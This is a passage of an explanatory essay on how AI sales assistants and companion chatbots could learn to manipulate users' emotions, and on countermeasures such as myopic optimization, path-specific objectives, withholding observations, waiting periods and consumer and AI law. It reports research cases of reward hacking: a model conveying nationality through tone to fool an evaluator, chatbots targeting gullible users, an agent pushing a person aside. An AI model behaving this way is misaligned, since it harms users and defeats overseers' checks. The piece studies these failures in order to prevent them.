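*MONA* states that the method can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and gives the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The checkout warning is also a single step, so the same limit applies. But MONA would remove the incentive to alarm a customer early just to learn whether she is susceptible, because that test lowers the immediate reward and helps only at later checkouts.

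The paper advises making each step so small that the system can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a chatbot, the natural step is one turn, but a single reply can both provoke an emotion and influence the choice that follows. Arousal takes a few seconds to rise, so a one-second step would put the warning and the sale in separate steps. But then no message would earn a commission, so the assistant would learn only from the overseer's approval.

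An overseer that disapproves of alarming messages could stop the checkout warning regardless of the horizon, but this protection would depend on how the overseer forms its judgements. In a third *MONA* experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from these summaries, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, an overseer that based its approval on sales would approve of alarming messages if they had increased sales.

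Software may be a poor substitute for a human overseer. Heath trained classifiers to give the approval, and the agent in his best run never cheated. But it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and Heath attributes the difference to too little training. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of their training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the system learned subtler manipulation. *MONA* doesn't recommend its own method for current systems, on the grounds that better monitoring is sufficient for them.

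### Rewarding predicted purchases

Designers can also change what the system is rewarded for. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Changing the user's opinions then earns the recommender no extra reward, but it still has an incentive to show her posts she would have liked anyway. *MONA* describes this design as a special case of its own method.

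For the shopping assistant, the reward would be the predicted probability that the customer would have bought insurance if nobody had alarmed her. Sending a warning would lose 0.05 and gain nothing. The early question would also lose its value, because the customer's answer can't change a prediction that depends only on what she was like before the conversation.

The difficulty is in training the predictor. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own. That excludes the influence of earlier posts, which is enough for opinions that shift gradually. But a single post can provoke an emotion and get a click within seconds. If the predictor learned from customers who had each seen one warning at the checkout, it would predict a purchase probability of 0.50 with a warning and 0.20 without, and the assistant would keep sending warnings.

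The operator could instead train the predictor on customers who read the message at least ten minutes before they chose. By then a warning adds only 0.009, so the assistant would lose by sending it. These customers must also have had no chance to commit themselves in the meantime. Otherwise, answers given in alarm would influence the purchases the predictor learns from.

### Path-specific objectives

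Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. The designers first decide which variables are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what values they should have and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions moods as an example. The system then learns to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through these variables. If $Z$ is the delicate variable and $\bar a$ is a harmless default action, an action $a$ earns

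$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

the utility that $a$ would bring if $Z$ had the value it would have had under $\bar a$. If the default is silence and the delicate variable is the customer's arousal at the checkout, a warning there earns 0.15. Silence earns 0.20, so the assistant stays silent.

The arousal nodes that the designers have to list depend on the route they want to block. Alarm can affect the final choice directly only if it is present at the checkout, so listing arousal in minute 60 is enough to block that route. This doesn't block the route through an early commitment. If the assistant sends its warning in minute 30, the customer's alarm raises the probability that she says yes to the early question, and the objective counts the purchases that follow from her answer. The warning still scores 0.25, compared with 0.24 for silence. To block this route too, the designers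 have to list arousal at every moment when the customer might commit herself, which means all 60 nodes if the assistant can ask its question at any time.

A safeguard that names the early answer would be too broad, since it would also deny the assistant credit for customers who said yes because the facts convinced them. One that names only arousal may be too narrow, because a companion can keep a user talking through curiosity or politeness without raising arousal much.

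The designers also have to estimate what the customer's arousal would have been without the assistant's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set this baseline: simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or keep it fixed at its current value. A fixed value may be reasonable for political opinions over an hour, but not for alarm. The table compares these baselines for a customer who arrives with an arousal of 0.5 because she has just read about an airline strike. The last row adds a baseline that treats every customer as calm.

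| Baseline | Purchase probability if the assistant makes its offer now | Purchase probability if it waits ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal stays at its current level | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Arousal fades normally | 0.35 | 0.205 |
| The customer is calm | 0.20 | 0.20 |

None of these baselines gives the assistant a reason to provoke alarm, but the second, the most realistic, gives it a reason to make its offer before the customer calms down. The same thing happens in a toy example in the paper, where an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts and a person standing beside a river blocks the shortest way. The ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. The agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round unless the person has already fallen in by accident, in which case it takes the short way.

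Farquhar and colleagues consider it desirable in many cases for an AI system to adapt to how people feel. At a checkout, however, this lets an assistant exploit alarm that it didn't cause. Treating every customer as calm would remove the incentive to do so, but the same assumption would be harmful in a chatbot that supports people in distress, because the chatbot would get no credit for noticing how they feel.

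Even a system with no incentive to alarm people can do so as a side effect. A factual message about cancelled flights might be worth sending for its information alone and still frighten some customers into buying insurance. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Brief alarm doesn't build up this way, provided the customer makes no commitment while she feels it.

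Under both redesigns, alarm still affects sales, but the system trains as if it didn't. In the simulated recommender, the researchers also had to apply their objective to the score used to choose which versions of the system to copy. An operator that trained its assistant this way but kept whichever version sold the most insurance would bring the incentive back.

### Hiding the moment of choice or the emotion

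Operators can also limit what the system observes. In the earlier example with the opened basket, an assistant that couldn't tell when the customer would choose, or whether she already had, did best by staying silent.

Hiding the timing of the choice from the assistant works only because each warning lowers the assistant's payoff. If each one lowered it by 0.01, the best evenly spaced schedule for an assistant that couldn't see when the choice was coming would be a warning about every seven minutes, or eight to nine an hour. An assistant that could see the basket would send just one. If alarming people didn't lower the payoff, perhaps because a worried tone was enough, an assistant that couldn't see the timing would keep customers alarmed throughout, so hiding it could make the experience worse for them.

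A companion chatbot necessarily receives the user's goodbye, because the user writes it in the chat. But the operator could replace the system's reply to every goodbye with a fixed, neutral message.

Hiding the customer's emotional state addresses a different problem. Farina points out in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that someone who wants to manipulate another person's emotions benefits from recognising them beforehand, to decide what to do, and afterwards, to check whether it worked. A system can recognise emotions from a person's words, clicks and scrolling speed as well as from facial expressions.

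The protection this gives depends on how many people are susceptible. In the example, warning everyone at the checkout is worthwhile for the assistant if more than one customer in six can be alarmed. If only one in ten can, the assistant will stay silent unless it knows which customers they are, in which case it will warn only them and gain an average of 0.025 per checkout.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that it would be hard to keep a chatbot from learning which users are susceptible to its influence. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else.

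A similar problem arises in *Agent Incentives*, where a university wants to predict applicants' grades without taking their race into account. The system's inputs leave out an applicant's race but include her high school, which race influences in this example. The system's incentive to respond to race ends only if the university also removes the high school from the inputs. Likewise, hiding the scrolling speed from the shopping assistant achieves little if the customer also types "I'm getting really worried about this".

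Hiding emotions from an AI system can also do harm, because a companion that can't detect distress can't direct a suicidal user to help. Farina accepts that recognising emotions can be beneficial in health care, for example when a person can't control how intense an emotion becomes and would welcome a warning. The operator could let one component watch for distress and call in support, and withhold its readings from the component that writes sales messages.

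### Making people wait

A delay before the choice works as a safeguard by giving the emotion time to fade. In the running example, the warning becomes unprofitable if customers wait more than about 5.2 minutes between the last warning and the checkout. The required wait is proportional to the emotion's half-life. If alarming customers costs nothing, the warning stays profitable however long the wait, but a longer wait can reduce its effect to less than one percentage point.

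| Half-life of the emotion | Wait until a warning costs more than it gains | Wait until it adds less than one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 28 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 hours 35 minutes | 4 hours 54 minutes |

A wait does not undo a commitment made before it, so the operator would also have to impose a wait before the early question. If that question came six minutes after the warning instead of immediately, the gain from the early warning would fall from 0.06 to less than 0.01.

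The system also must not write a new alarming message when the wait ends. If the site moves its insurance offer to an email the next day but lets the assistant write that email, the assistant can alarm the customer again just as they decide whether to buy. The text of the offer therefore needs to be fixed in advance, or at least outside the assistant's control.

A waiting period is the wrong safeguard for someone who wants to leave, because a delay before cancellation helps the operator. A user who says goodbye to an AI companion should be able to go immediately.

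### The right to change one's mind

Consumer law usually gives buyers time to reconsider after a purchase. In the European Union, people who buy something online can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing. Travel insurance that runs for less than a month is exempt, so the right would not protect every customer of the travel site. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online.

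A right to cancel protects customers less than a waiting period before they choose, because the purchase stands unless the customer acts. Even if a cancelled policy earns no commission, a warning at the checkout is still profitable unless more than five in six of the customers who bought only out of alarm later cancel.

A rate that high seems unlikely. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), by the law professor Jeff Sovern, surveyed businesses whose customers had such a right and found that few customers used it. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied with their purchases. But in the bargaining experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, most people who had rejected an unfair offer also kept to their decision when they could revise it a day later. Once the alarm has passed, the customer may have no particular reason to think about the policy.

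### What the law says about timing

The EU AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

This wording doesn't depend on how long before the decision the manipulation occurs, so the same test applies to a last-minute provocation and an early one. Buying an unnecessary insurance policy would rarely amount to significant harm. But according to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, harm can accumulate over time. That could matter for an AI companion that keeps a user up night after night, even if each appeal extends the conversation by only a minute or two.

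The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This excludes a chatbot that infers alarm from what a customer types, even though the text may be enough for the chatbot to time a warning.

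Two US state laws on companion chatbots require reminders at set times, but the intervals are hours long. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires reminders at the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, so a companion that couldn't detect distress at all would be hard to reconcile with them.

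A chat that ends within three hours may never reach the second reminder, while an emotional appeal after a goodbye works within seconds. A suggestion to take a break also prompts the user to decide whether to leave, at a time the operator knows in advance. The reminder would protect a minor better if the companion could not follow it with a plea to stay.
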